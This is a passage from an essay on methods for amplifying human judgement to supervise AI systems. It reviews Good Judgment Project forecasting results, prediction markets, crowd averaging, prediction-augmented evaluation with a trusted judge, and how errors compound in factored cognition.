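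The baseline for pooled forecasts was a simple average of forecasts from people working alone. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) compared two such control pools, one made up of the project's own forecasters and the other of forecasters who were less able or less involved. The project's own pool was more accurate, so when a group beat the weaker pool, part of its lead may have come from recruitment.

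### Training and teamwork

The training took about 45 minutes. The more effective of the two courses taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Mellers and colleagues report the following average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
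|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Among people working alone, this course lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.04 in every period of both years. Its effect on teams in the second year was less consistent. Training isn't amplification, because it makes each judge better without combining anyone's judgements. But it requires few resources, and a supervisor could use it alongside any amplification method.

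Teamwork had a larger effect. In the middle period, people in teams scored 0.06 to 0.08 better than people who had the same training but worked alone. An improvement of 0.08, from 0.36 to 0.28, is the difference between consistently giving 58% to what turns out to happen and giving it 63%.

These scores belong to individual team members, who each entered their own forecast and did not have to agree with their teammates. The comparison is therefore between a person who could consult a dozen or more colleagues and a person who had none. Forecasting with colleagues to consult resembles iterated amplification more closely than pooling does.

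Hearing other people's reasons seems to have helped forecasters more than seeing their forecasts. In the middle period of the first year, untrained people scored 0.40 when they worked alone, 0.39 when they could also see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and 0.33 when they worked in a team, where lower is better. Team members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning, and those who commented more were somewhat more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2. However, the teams also received extra instruction in weighing evidence and criticising constructively, so conversation may not explain the whole difference.

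The size of the gain from teamwork is uncertain. People chose which questions to answer, and team members answered fewer, which may explain some of the gap in raw scores. Mellers and colleagues still found a clear advantage for teams after adjusting scores for each question's difficulty. But Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018) analysed 982 forecasters from the second and third years in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, and found that randomly assigned teams did only slightly better than individuals. In *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy*, Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan also found gains from discussion in online groups, though on only eight questions.

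### Superforecasters

After the first year, the project put the five most accurate people from each of its twelve experimental groups into five elite teams and called these 60 people superforecasters. In the second year they scored 0.09 to 0.15 better than trained members of ordinary teams, the largest gap in the table.

If the superforecasters' first-year success had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average. They didn't in either of the next two years, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. That is good evidence of skill, but it doesn't rule out some luck in the first year. The superforecasters also moved to better teams, and working with better colleagues could have hidden some decline.

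Horowitz and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the elite teams from the talent of their members by comparing people who had barely qualified with people who had barely missed out. The two groups had almost the same accuracy in the first year, so a difference in the second year would probably come from the invitation to an elite team. Those who were invited improved by 0.265 standard deviations relative to the others, with a standard error of 0.035. The estimate includes people who declined, so the effect of joining was probably larger. But an invitation brought training and a prestigious title as well as better teammates, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

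A supervisor who pools forecasts might still find an elite team less useful than a large crowd. *Crowd Prediction Systems* tested this on 136 questions in the fourth year. The table gives the Brier scores of the pooled forecasts, with the number of forecasters in brackets.

| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404) | 0.173 (122) |
| Team forecasts, pooled by an algorithm | 0.203 (430) | 0.156 (139) |

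The superforecasters' pooled score was about 0.045 better than the ordinary crowd's, a 21% improvement, although there were fewer than a third as many superforecasters. Even a simple average of their forecasts beat the best algorithm applied to the ordinary crowd. The gap overstates what a supervisor would gain by keeping only the best forecasters, because the ordinary crowd had already lost its top performers to the elite groups and 62% of its members were new that year.

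To see what the superforecasters did better, it helps to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is low when events happen about as often as forecasters predict. Discrimination is high when forecasters give clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. In the fourth year, the superforecasters' pooled team forecasts had a calibration error of 0.009 and discrimination of 0.44, compared with 0.008 and 0.37 for the ordinary teams. Both pools were well calibrated, and the superforecasters' whole advantage came from better discrimination.

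Small groups of strong forecasters have dominated other systems too. In *Wanted*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that a few dozen of the thousands of participants in the DAGGRE forecasting system provided most of its value. But the top forecasters in one tournament may not do best in another. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* mentions the CSET Foretell tournament, in which a team that included one of the article's writers had a relative Brier score four times better than the designated team of top forecasters.

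### Does choosing better people count as amplification?

Choosing the best forecaster out of 2,000 and ignoring the rest finds a better judge who already existed. This isn't amplification, because it doesn't combine anyone's judgements, and it can't produce a judgement beyond the ability of the best forecaster available. An elite team does combine judgements, and the study of people who narrowly qualified suggests that joining one makes its members better forecasters. The superforecasters' results therefore mix the effect of selection with amplification from teamwork and pooling.

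Selection needs a record of past answers that somebody could score. A supervisor can find good forecasters by asking hundreds of questions and waiting a year for the outcomes. It is much harder to find good judges of whether an AI system's research plan is safe, unless forecasting skill carries over or there are similar plans whose results are already known.

Personal traits and habits can partly substitute for a track record when selecting forecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a statistical model that predicts a forecaster's accuracy from intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, working conditions and effort. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with actual accuracy, so they accounted for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between people. A supervisor could measure many of these factors without waiting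 for outcomes.

Selection can still help amplification, because starting the iterated loop with a better person would presumably give each later model a better judge to imitate.

### Weighted pools and prediction markets

The project's pooling algorithm improved on a simple average by using only recent forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and then extremizing the result, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%. For ordinary teams in the fourth year, it kept the most recent 20% of forecasts on each question, gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of a typical one, and multiplied the log-odds of the pooled forecast by 1.5.

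In the first year, Ungar and colleagues found that extremizing helped most, and weighting people by their scores on intelligence, personality and knowledge tests helped least. Asking people to rate their own expertise also added little, because they were poor at judging how much they knew compared with others.

The best multiplier for extremizing was between 3 and 4 in the first year, much higher than the 1.5 that the project later used for ordinary teams. The later figure may be lower partly because team members worked together and so shared more of their information. The algorithm used then also removed old forecasts and favoured accurate people before extremizing, which would leave less to correct.

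In the fourth year, the full algorithm improved on a simple average by less than the superforecasters improved on the ordinary crowd. When applied to the superforecasters' forecasts, it still improved the pooled score, lowering it by roughly 0.02, because it combined the same forecasts more effectively.

A prediction market combines judgements through trading. In the project's markets, which used play money, a contract paid $100 if an event happened and nothing if it did not. A trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance should buy at any price below $60, so the current price serves as the market's forecast. Some of the markets matched buyers with sellers, while others used an automated trader that always offered a price. If people have bought *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares, the automated trader charges

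price of "yes" = $100 × e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

where *b* controls how quickly the price moves. The project set *b* to 250, so buying the first 100 "yes" shares raised the price from $50 to $59.87. *Crowd Prediction Systems* reports a randomised test with more than 1,300 traders, in which markets with the automated trader were more accurate, especially on questions that attracted few trades.

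*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compared prediction polls, which pool people's probability estimates, with prediction markets that match buyers with sellers. The study randomly assigned more than 2,400 people and covered 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts, but team polls beat the markets once the researchers weighted the forecasts, discounted old ones and recalibrated the result. Superforecasters took no part in this comparison, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so they cannot account for the teams' success.

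The fourth-year scores suggest that the choice between team polls and markets makes little difference. Team polls scored about 0.015 better than markets with an automated trader, but the difference was not statistically significant. Teams have a practical advantage because their members gain by explaining what they know, whereas a trader who shares a discovery before buying may lose the profit from it.

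### Bias, information and noise

Training, teamwork and selection all improved accuracy, but possibly for different reasons. A 2021 analysis of the tournament by Satopää and colleagues divides the gains into less bias, more information and less noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in someone's forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the rest.

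Suppose the best available evidence justifies a forecast of 80% on half of all questions and 20% on the other half. The table shows how each fault would affect the expected Brier score.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all the evidence correctly | 80% or 20% | 0.32 |
| Biased: always 20 points too high | 100% or 40% | 0.40 |
| Noisy: 20 points too high or too low at random | 60% or 100%; 0% or 40% | 0.40 |
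| Has less information, but is well calibrated | 60% or 40% | 0.48 |

Averaging many forecasts brings the score back to 0.32 when the forecasters are noisy and their errors are independent, but leaves it at 0.40 when they all have the same bias. The less-informed forecasters' average still scores 0.48 if they all know the same things, but pooling and extremizing their forecasts can improve the score if they know different things.

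According to the blog Entropic Thoughts' summary of the analysis, training helped almost entirely by reducing noise, even though the course aimed to correct biases. Teamwork also helped mostly by reducing noise, perhaps because teammates keep each other from overreacting to unimportant news. Teams gained information as well, mainly in the short term. Superforecasters outperformed ordinary teams mostly because their forecasts were less noisy.

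If so, the methods partly duplicate each other. When a supervisor averages hundreds of forecasts, this already removes much of the private noise that training would remove, so training would improve the pooled forecast less than it improves each person. The tournament scores fit this idea. In the second year, individual superforecasters led trained members of ordinary teams by 0.09 or more, while in the fourth year the superforecasters' pooled forecasts led those of a larger ordinary crowd by less than 0.05. The comparison is rough because the questions and people differed between the two years. But since some lead remained, the superforecasters must also have had an advantage that averaging the larger crowd could not reproduce.

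Less noise, whatever its source, is valuable to one person supervising alone, but a large panel may benefit more from extra information or a different bias.

### Who the forecasters beat

The project's teamwork experiment shows that people with teammates forecast better than the average person working alone, and its experiments on superforecasters, algorithms and markets show which large group to prefer. None of these comparisons tests whether a pooled forecast beats the best single judge a supervisor could have picked in advance. The best individual superforecasters had scores very close to those of the project's pooled forecasts. A supervisor could not have known exactly who would come top, but the close scores suggest that a pool may offer little over a very good forecaster, apart from removing the need to guess who that is.

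The project also didn't compare a team with one person given the team's total working time. Some of the superforecasters' lead probably came from extra work. In the second year they answered 95 questions on average, compared with 61 for members of ordinary teams, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6. Mellers and colleagues found that the effects of training and teamwork remained after accounting for how late people forecast and how often they updated. This addresses part of the concern, but people who update equally often may still spend different amounts of time on research.

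The comparison with experts is the most relevant to supervising AI, and people often overstate its result. In a study by Goldstein and colleagues, the forecast that beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information came from the project's wider pool, in which superforecasters were a small minority. According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, the algorithm that produced this forecast took recent forecasts from a selection of participants, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, and then extremized the result. *Crowd Prediction Systems* instead cites the study as showing that superforecasters in teams were more accurate than the analysts.

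This makes the result less informative about superforecasters but more interesting for amplification, because it suggests that a combined judge built mostly from ordinary volunteers can beat specialists who have better information. However, Tetlock's earlier work on political judgement suggests that expertise in the analysts' field adds less to forecasting accuracy than one would expect. A crowd of volunteers might do much worse in a field such as computer security, where specialists can do things that amateurs cannot.

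### The case against simple pooling

Two large analyses of professional economic forecasts, which Douven cites as a caution about crowds, cast doubt on how much averaging achieves. Both use the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict quantities such as unemployment up to a year ahead. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined almost 10,000 forecasting rounds. The average forecast beat every economist in less than 2% of the rounds, and most of the economists in less than 70%.

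Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, extended the work to 15,455 rounds, with an average of 35 economists in each.

| Forecast | Average error, as a share of the true value |
|---|---|
| Standard statistical model | 31% |
| Economist picked at random | 22% |
| Mean or median of the economists | About 20% |
| Most accurate economist in each round | 15% |

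Some researchers conclude that crowds' reputation for accuracy probably rests on selective attention to their successes. In the best-known example, from 1907, the average guess of an ox's weight at an English fair was exactly right. In three less famous experiments, the average guess was wrong by 16.5% for the number of sweets in a jar, 1.8% for the length of a strip of paper and 28.4% for the number of pages in a book. The best individual guesses were wrong by 0.9%, 0.4% and 2%, respectively.

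We should expect a gain this small from averaging economists if they make the same mistakes. If their errors average zero and follow a bell curve, a fall from 22% to 20% among 35 people implies that the errors have a correlation of about 0.8. By the formula for correlated judges, 35 such economists are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones. This is plausible because they read the same statistics and miss the same recessions.

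Some of the figures make pooling look worse than it is. Nobody could have known beforehand which economist would be the most accurate in each round. A few very large misses also dominate the average errors, so the averages may not show how much pooling helps on an ordinary question. The pooled forecast was within 5% of the truth in 58% of rounds, but it was wrong by more than 100% in about 3%.

Douven replies that a crowd's accuracy depends on who is in it, how researchers ask for forecasts and how they combine them. The economists' surveys tested only the mean and the median, without weights, selection or discussion. The tournament's larger gains came from adding these. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, also describes the simple average as surprisingly robust. It suggests that relying on one expert may be worthwhile when forecasters differ widely in skill, and that a small,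 selected crowd can offer competence and some diversity.

So the criticism holds against the idea that averaging any group of experts produces remarkable accuracy. It is weaker against averaging when the alternative is one expert of unknown quality, because the average still did slightly better and is easy to compute once the forecasts exist. Reia and Fontanari found that pooled forecasts tended to be worse when the economists' estimates were further apart, presumably because hard questions cause both disagreement and error. A supervisor could therefore treat wide disagreement as a sign not to trust the average.

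### Distant questions, vague questions and missing reasons

The tournament tested short-range forecasting. Across its four years, the typical question stayed open for 82 days, and the longest in the first two years lasted 418 days. The tournament therefore offers no direct evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

Even within this range, accuracy fell quickly as forecasters looked further ahead. The superforecasters' average score (lower is better) was 0.07 in a question's last week but 0.25 in its first. When ordinary and elite forecasters said they were 100% certain early in a question, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% near the end. Reia and Fontanari found that economists' pooled forecasts of national output were about three times as accurate for the current quarter as for a year later.

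The better crowd forecasting methods kept their lead when questions were hardest. Superforecasters had a large advantage in the first week, and pooled polls had their biggest advantage over markets at the start of long-running questions. This suggests that the same methods might remain the best available for more distant questions, though it doesn't show that their answers would be accurate enough to use.

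Rare events make it hard to judge forecasters, however far ahead they are predicting. One question asked whether a lethal confrontation would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate of such events, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question and untrained individuals 1.31, roughly the scores for constant forecasts of 15% and 19%. This doesn't prove that the teams reasoned badly, since events with a 15% chance do sometimes happen. Dozens of questions are needed to tell good judges from lucky ones, which is a problem when the events that matter most are rare.

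A forecasting question also needs a precise meaning. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that every question in the tournament had an explicit end date, while many real problems are less clearly defined. Someone who wants to know whether Italy's government is stable has to ask something narrower, such as whether its prime minister will leave office by a certain day. The crowd may answer that question well without showing whether the government is stable, because a leader can stay in office while losing the ability to govern. The tournament's scores did not measure the judgement needed to choose the right narrow question.

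A pooled probability comes without an explanation. If a panel gives an AI system's plan a 30% chance of failure, the system's developers don't know which step to repair. The panel's members may have had incompatible reasons, and after weighting and extremizing, the final figure may be one that none of them gave. Without an explanation, the figure is hard to challenge or to apply when circumstances change.

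Teams are a partial remedy, because the project encouraged members to explain their forecasts to each other. Horowitz and colleagues analysed these explanations and found that more cooperative teams, and teams that reasoned more explicitly about probabilities, did better. A supervisor could read such explanations alongside the pooled figure. But the tournament scored only the probabilities, so forecasters who gave the same good number earned the same score even if some of their arguments were bad.

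## Predicting what a trusted judge would conclude

Tournament organisers score forecasts against events, but no event will settle whether a research paper is good, or whether British law before the Industrial Revolution favoured industry more than continental European law did. For questions like these, an organiser can appoint a trusted judge, whose considered verdict counts as the answer. Other people forecast the verdict, and the organiser scores their forecasts against it.

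The judge rules on only a few questions, chosen at random, because the forecasts would add little if the judge ruled on all of them. Ozzie Gooen, who was building a forecasting platform at the time, described this method in 2018 as prediction-augmented evaluation. In his example, a reviewer called Samantha gives research papers careful scores from 1 to 10. Many people trust her scores, but there are far more papers than she can read. Over a month, other people predict her scores for 100 papers. She then reviews ten of them, chosen at random, and the predictions serve as the scores for the other 90.

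Gooen distinguished two benefits, "scaling", which meant answering more questions than the judge could, and "amplification", which meant improving the judge's own work, for instance by letting her read the predictors' sources. He expected scaling to matter more, at least at first. Scaling could also improve the verdicts indirectly, because a reviewer who normally spends four hours on a paper could spend forty on each of the few she still had to judge.

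### Why sampling rewards effort on every question

The ten papers Samantha will review are drawn after the forecasts are in, so every paper has the same chance of earning the predictors money. If they knew the ten in advance, they would have no financial reason to work on the rest.

Suppose an hour of research on a question would add *R* dollars to a forecaster's pay if the judge rules on that question, and the chance of a ruling is *s*. The hour is then worth *s* × *R* dollars on average. The table shows what happens when the organiser adds questions but the judge can rule on only eight.

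| Questions | Chance of a ruling | Extra pay if the judge rules | Average value of an hour's research | Total extra pay for an hour on every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | $25 | $20 | $200 |
| 100 | 8% | $25 | $2 | $200 |
| 100 | 8% | $250 | $20 | $2,000 |

Few people will do an hour's research for $2, so as the sampling rate falls, the organiser must raise the pay for each judged question in proportion to keep participants working. The judge's workload stays the same, but the prize money grows with the number of questions.

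A low sampling rate also makes the results depend more on luck. If a forecaster does well on 60 questions out of 100 and badly on 40, there is about one chance in six that most of the eight judged questions come from the 40. The organiser has a similar problem when checking the group's work. If five of the 100 group forecasts are badly wrong, there is a 65% chance that the judge sees none of them.

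The judge could instead rule on the forecasts that look most doubtful. Gooen thought this might be more efficient, but predictors might then concentrate on the questions they expected the judge to pick. The judged questions would also no longer be a fair sample, so the group's accuracy on them would be a poor guide to its accuracy on the others. A compromise is to choose questions at random but give important ones a higher chance of being picked.

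### Forecasting one researcher's verdicts

In December 2019, Lagerros, Goldhaber and Gooen published a trial of the method in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. Their judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher who writes "epistemic spot checks", blog posts that test a sample of a book's claims to judge whether the book is trustworthy. The organisers chose her because she had a reputation for reliable work and had already published many of them.

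Van Nostrand took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, David Landes's history of the Industrial Revolution, and rated the importance of each. One was the claim about Britain's legal climate, and another concerned how the average French wage compared with the British one before the Industrial Revolution. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate, which the organisers called her prior.

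Nineteen forecasters then had a few weeks to predict what she would conclude after researching each claim for about 45 minutes. They came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting experiments. The organisers had met these people largely through other forecasting platforms and events connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some were about as skilled as superforecasters, and others had little experience. Each received a basic fee plus a payment that depended on how far their forecasts beat the group's average.

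Eight of the ten claims were drawn at random, and Van Nostrand then spent six hours judging them. For most claims, she gave a range of probabilities within which she expected her confidence to fall after ten more hours of research. A wide range meant that more work might well change her mind. In an earlier trial, which she describes in *Epistemic Spot Checks The Fall of Rome* (2019), she expected to be 68–92% confident that a summary of one historian's views was accurate.

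Before Van Nostrand judged a claim, the organisers gave her a list of the sources and arguments in the forecasters' comments, without their probabilities or opinions. For example, one forecaster thought the claim about British law was probably true, because the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed the power of the monarchy and strengthened merchants. The list included this point about the two events but not the forecaster's conclusion. Once she had reached her verdicts, she could read everything and revise them, but she changed none.

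After this trial, the organisers ran a slightly different version with workers from Positly, an online platform for small paid tasks. They averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages with a variant of the log score.

| Who predicted the verdicts | Average log score | Roughly equivalent to giving what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 forecasters from the organisers' network | −0.5 | 70% |
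| Online crowdworkers | About −4 | 5% |
| Van Nostrand's three-minute priors | About −4 | 5% |

The organisers' comparisons with 70% and 5% imply base-2 logarithms, since natural logarithms would give about 61% and 2%. The organisers warn that these comparisons are only a guide, because forecasters were predicting a whole range of probabilities rather than a yes-or-no event. If the scores behave like ordinary log scores, a gap of 3.5 means that the network group typically gave Van Nostrand's verdicts about eleven times the probability they had under her own priors.

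### How much of the gain came from research?

A three-minute guess is easy to beat, especially on the log score, which heavily penalises overconfidence. Suppose we divide the scale from 0% to 100% into ten equal bands, and a hasty judge puts 90% of her probability on one band and about 1% on each of the others. She scores −0.15 if the final verdict falls in her favoured band and −6.5 if it falls in any other.

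Suppose somebody who knows no history averages her guess with a flat one that gives every band 10%. Her score becomes −1.0 when her favoured band is right and −4.2 when it is wrong. This improves her average score if she is wrong more than about a quarter of the time, though it adds no information about the claim. Something similar may have happened in the trial. According to *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, averaging the forecasts with a flat distribution would have improved them further.

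Most of the network group's gain came from the first two predictions on each claim. The organisers suggest that averaging two or three forecasts may have added most of the uncertainty that the priors lacked. They also note that the first person to predict on most questions was one of the best forecasters in the trial, so the gain may have come largely from that person. Another possible explanation is that later forecasters stayed close to the group average, which they could see before answering. The organisers left it to future experiments to separate these explanations.

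### What the forecasts cost

The organisers estimated that a group forecast from the network cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. The estimate includes the value of the forecasters' time, based on a survey, but not the time the organisers spent running the trial.

To measure the benefit, they treated the average of Van Nostrand's final range as the true answer. They then scored her prior, her verdict and the group's forecast against it, giving more weight to important claims:

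benefit = (group's score − prior's score) / (verdict's score − prior's score)

They report a benefit-cost ratio of 72% in one place and 73% in another. The group cost 120% as much as Van Nostrand's research, so it supplied about 0.72 × 1.2, or 86%, as much information. The crowdworkers' benefit was negative because they gave her average answer less probability than she had in her priors.

At these prices the method saves the judge's time but not money. If an organiser has 100 claims and Van Nostrand judges eight, the forecasts cost as much as 120 of her verdicts, and her own eight bring the total to 128. Having her judge all 100 claims would cost less, but it would take her 75 hours instead of six.

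The organisers argue that the method can be worthwhile even at a ratio below 100%, because many forecasters can work at the same time. If forecasters could provide 10% of a judge's value at 1% of the cost, they could do a first pass over hundreds of claims and leave the hard ones to the judge. Van Nostrand also thought the forecasters' research had saved her between nothing and an hour per question, though she kept no detailed records.

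In the comments on *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, a reader doubted that forecasters are easier to find than another researcher like Van Nostrand. The organisers estimated that each forecaster spent an average of 30 minutes on a claim, not much less than her 45. If the forecasters are also generalist researchers, the method replaces one researcher with several who do similar work. The reply was that the relevant question is what else these people could do with their time, and that it is useful to know that others can do her work at all.

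This objection points to a comparison that the trial lacked, between forecasting and simply hiring more researchers. An organiser with 100 claims could hire a few more and give each of them a share. Forecasting has some advantages over this. Scores show how accurate each contributor is, so an organiser can admit people without credentials, and 100 probabilities are easier to combine than 20 reports. But the trial did not test whether these advantages outweigh the extra work of having several people assess the same claim.

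### How strong is the evidence?

Lagerros, Goldhaber and Gooen call their work an exploration rather than an experiment. They tested several ideas at once and made some decisions as they went along. For instance, they added the crowdworkers once they saw that a comparison would be useful, and they doubled the forecasters' payments after seeing the results because the original scheme had been too harsh. They published all their data and don't describe any single result as highly robust.

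With only eight judged claims, the average scores are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped for roughly 80–90% of the forecasting period. However, the network group did better than the crowdworkers on every claim, which would be unlikely if the groups were equally good. The same people forecast all the claims, so the eight results are not independent, but they still make a real difference between the groups more plausible than the overlap suggests.

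The reason for the difference is less clear. The crowdworkers did not know that the judge was Van Nostrand, so they could not study her earlier posts. They put in less effort, and none used the platform's more flexible ways of entering a forecast, which help avoid large losses. The network group may have won because of skill, effort, better use of the software or familiarity with Van Nostrand.

Earlier in 2019 the organisers had run two smaller trials with Van Nostrand, on books about the fall of Rome, and the group forecasts predicted her verdicts poorly. Those trials involved only about a tenth as much forecasting effort, which may explain their worse results. But three trials with one judge are too few to show how reliably the method works.

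The filtered comments can also make the forecasts self-fulfilling. If forecasters find three articles that support a claim and the judge then reads them, she is more likely to agree with the forecasters whether or not the claim is true. The organisers acknowledge this risk. Removing opinions from the comments does not eliminate it, because the forecasters have still chosen much of the evidence she sees.

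### When the judge is wrong

In one of the trials on Rome, Van Nostrand checked the claim that no ships were larger than Roman merchant ships until the 15th century. As she recalls in *What Comes After Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019), she and three forecasters searched for the claim online and found what looked like confirmation. At the last moment she thought to check Chinese ships, which had overtaken Roman ones about a century earlier. She says she caught the mistake only because she already knew how advanced China had been. Without that knowledge, the judge and the forecasters would have agreed on the wrong answer, and the forecasters would have earned good scores.

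According to *Epistemic Spot Check The Fate of Rome Kyle Harper* (2019), she misread the book's explanation of Roman population growth and noticed only when she wrote up her results. The forecasters had therefore been predicting her answer to a question that differed from the book's claim. She later spent 17 hours rereading the book and investigating its claims. In *Epistemic (Spot Check?)* (2019), she reports that she still liked it but trusted it much less than she had after her first check, which took about two hours.

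The main trial also tested whether more time would change Van Nostrand's verdicts. She spent three further hours on each of two randomly chosen claims, and for the others she reread her notes a week later and gave new answers. The organisers concluded that she was highly consistent. But she writes in *Epistemic Spot Check* (2019) that the two chosen claims happened to be the ones that benefited least from extra time, because they were narrow factual questions with little material to read. On several other claims she had stopped after an hour while still very uncertain, because narrowing her range would have taken much longer. The test is therefore weak evidence about the claims on which more research was most likely to change her mind. Rereading her notes tested whether she would turn the same beliefs into the same numbers, which she could do even if the beliefs were wrong.

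Even if Van Nostrand were perfectly consistent, the trial could not show that many people together judge better than she does, because the scores measure how well the group agreed with her. Whenever the group was right and she was wrong, it lost points. Under the organisers' formula, a group could score above 100% only by being more confident than she was about her own average answer. The trial does provide evidence that a group can imitate a slow, careful judge on questions she has not yet researched. This is closer to the imitation step of iterated amplification, with forecasters in place of the trained model, than to the step that is supposed to produce a better judge. The forecasters' comments may have improved her verdicts, but nobody compared those verdicts with ones she reached without the comments.

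Gooen later argued, in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, that the judge doesn't need to be better than the group. Suppose well-calibrated forecasters have shared everything they know and put a claim at 70%. A judge who investigates further might end up at 90% or 50%, but she should average 70%, since otherwise the forecasters would not have been calibrated. Her extra research adds luck to the forecasters' scores without improving their incentives. Gooen concludes that the judge's main task is to check that the forecasts are reasonably calibrated, which requires roughly the information the forecasters had.

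This would make judging much less work, but it weakens the protection against errors the forecasters share. A judge who knew only what the forecasters knew would have accepted the claim about Roman ships. Gooen acknowledges that calibration can't be assumed, and a group that makes the same mistake on many questions is not calibrated. The judge can discover this only by sometimes investigating further than the forecasters did.

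### Proposed improvements

The organisers suggest asking forecasters for their own opinion as well as their prediction of the judge's, to find out when she may be wrong. Someone who predicts her verdicts accurately but disagrees with them understands her reasoning and may know something she does not. The surprisingly popular rule also relies on people who understand why others will disagree with them. But a person can understand the judge and still disagree because of a bias or an interest in the outcome, so such disagreement is a reason to investigate but not enough to overrule her.

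They also propose using several judges, scoring them on how well they predict their own later conclusions, and asking for more detailed explanations of each verdict. Rubrics would make the process easier to check, but too many rules would defeat the purpose of using a judge, which is to answer questions that are hard to reduce to rules.

The organisers also hoped to design payments that reward forecasters for helping each other. In the trial, anyone who shared a useful source raised the group average, which reduced their own payment. Several people wrote detailed comments anyway, perhaps because they knew Van Nostrand would read them, but they did not discuss each other's reasoning.

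Better payments would not help if the questions that are easiest to delegate are also the least important. The organisers give the extreme example of an investor who funds one startup in 100 and earns most of her returns from it. Forecasters who give every startup a 1% chance of being funded would have an average log score of about −0.08, far better than the network group's −0.5, but would not help her find the one she wants. A supervisor looking for rare but serious faults in an AI system's work would have the same difficulty. Later work, including a proof-of-concept experiment in November 2020 on predicting the value of small altruistic projects, moved towards practical decisions of this sort.

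The organisers also considered repeating the trial on questions with known answers, without showing the judge any comments. This would show how much the comments had influenced her and let the organisers compare her accuracy directly with the group's. Some suitable questions could come from history. *Predicting The Past* (2026) proposes that historians state what they think happened where records are missing, so that later discoveries or declassified documents can show who was right. If forecasters and a judge both answered such questions before the evidence appeared, an organiser could count how often the group was right when the judge was wrong.

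## Dividing a question among people who each see only a part

Factored cognition means solving a hard question by splitting it into sub-questions that people can answer without seeing the whole. People who pool their forecasts, by contrast, all answer the same question. Ought (2018), which ran experiments on factored cognition in 2018 and 2019, described the parts as small pieces of work for agents "who don't know the big picture".

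Splitting a question among several people is useful when it is too large for any one of them, unlike pooling, which reduces errors on questions that each person can already attempt. The strict form of factored cognition goes further than the division of labour in an ordinary company. Engineers who design a car's brakes know they are building a car, but someone who works on part of a physics problem need not know that the problem is about physics. This suits iterated amplification, in which each helper sees only its own sub-question. Short tasks also make training easier, because developers can collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes but very few of what a person does in ten years.

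In Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session from 2022, a staff member gave the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a medical study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. The question splits like this:

- Were the participants unaware of which treatment they got?
  - Did the study use a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs discuss placebos?
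    - Does this particular paragraph report one?
  - Did participants know whether they had been given it?
- Were the researchers unaware too?

The person at the bottom gets one paragraph and replies with a confidence level and the most relevant phrases. Someone else combines several of these replies to decide whether there was a placebo. The person at the top needs only two answers, one about the participants and one about the researchers, so nobody has to read the whole paper.

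The same example shows how splitting a question can go wrong. Suppose the methods section describes identical capsules, and a table of side effects eight pages later mentions that the real drug turned patients' urine orange. One person reads the methods section and correctly reports a placebo, while another reads the table and correctly reports a side effect. But unless someone thinks to ask whether patients could have guessed their group, the final answer will be wrong.

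### How errors compound

Mistakes in the parts are a more obvious danger. Suppose an answer depends on twenty steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that all twenty steps are right is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Accuracy of each step | All 5 steps right | All 20 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
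| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A wrong sub-answer doesn't always make the verdict wrong. If someone overlooks the placebo in one paragraph, another paragraph may also mention it. But when all twenty steps must be right, each needs an accuracy of about 99.7% to give a 95% chance of success. If each step starts at 95% accuracy, a checker would have to catch and correct about 19 of every 20 mistakes.

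Having several people answer each step can achieve this if they make different mistakes. When three people answer and the majority wins, a step is right 99.3% of the time and all twenty are right 86% of the time. With five people per step, all twenty are right 98% of the time, but this takes 100 answers instead of 20. If 1% of steps mislead everybody, however, adding voters cannot raise the chance of getting all twenty right above 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

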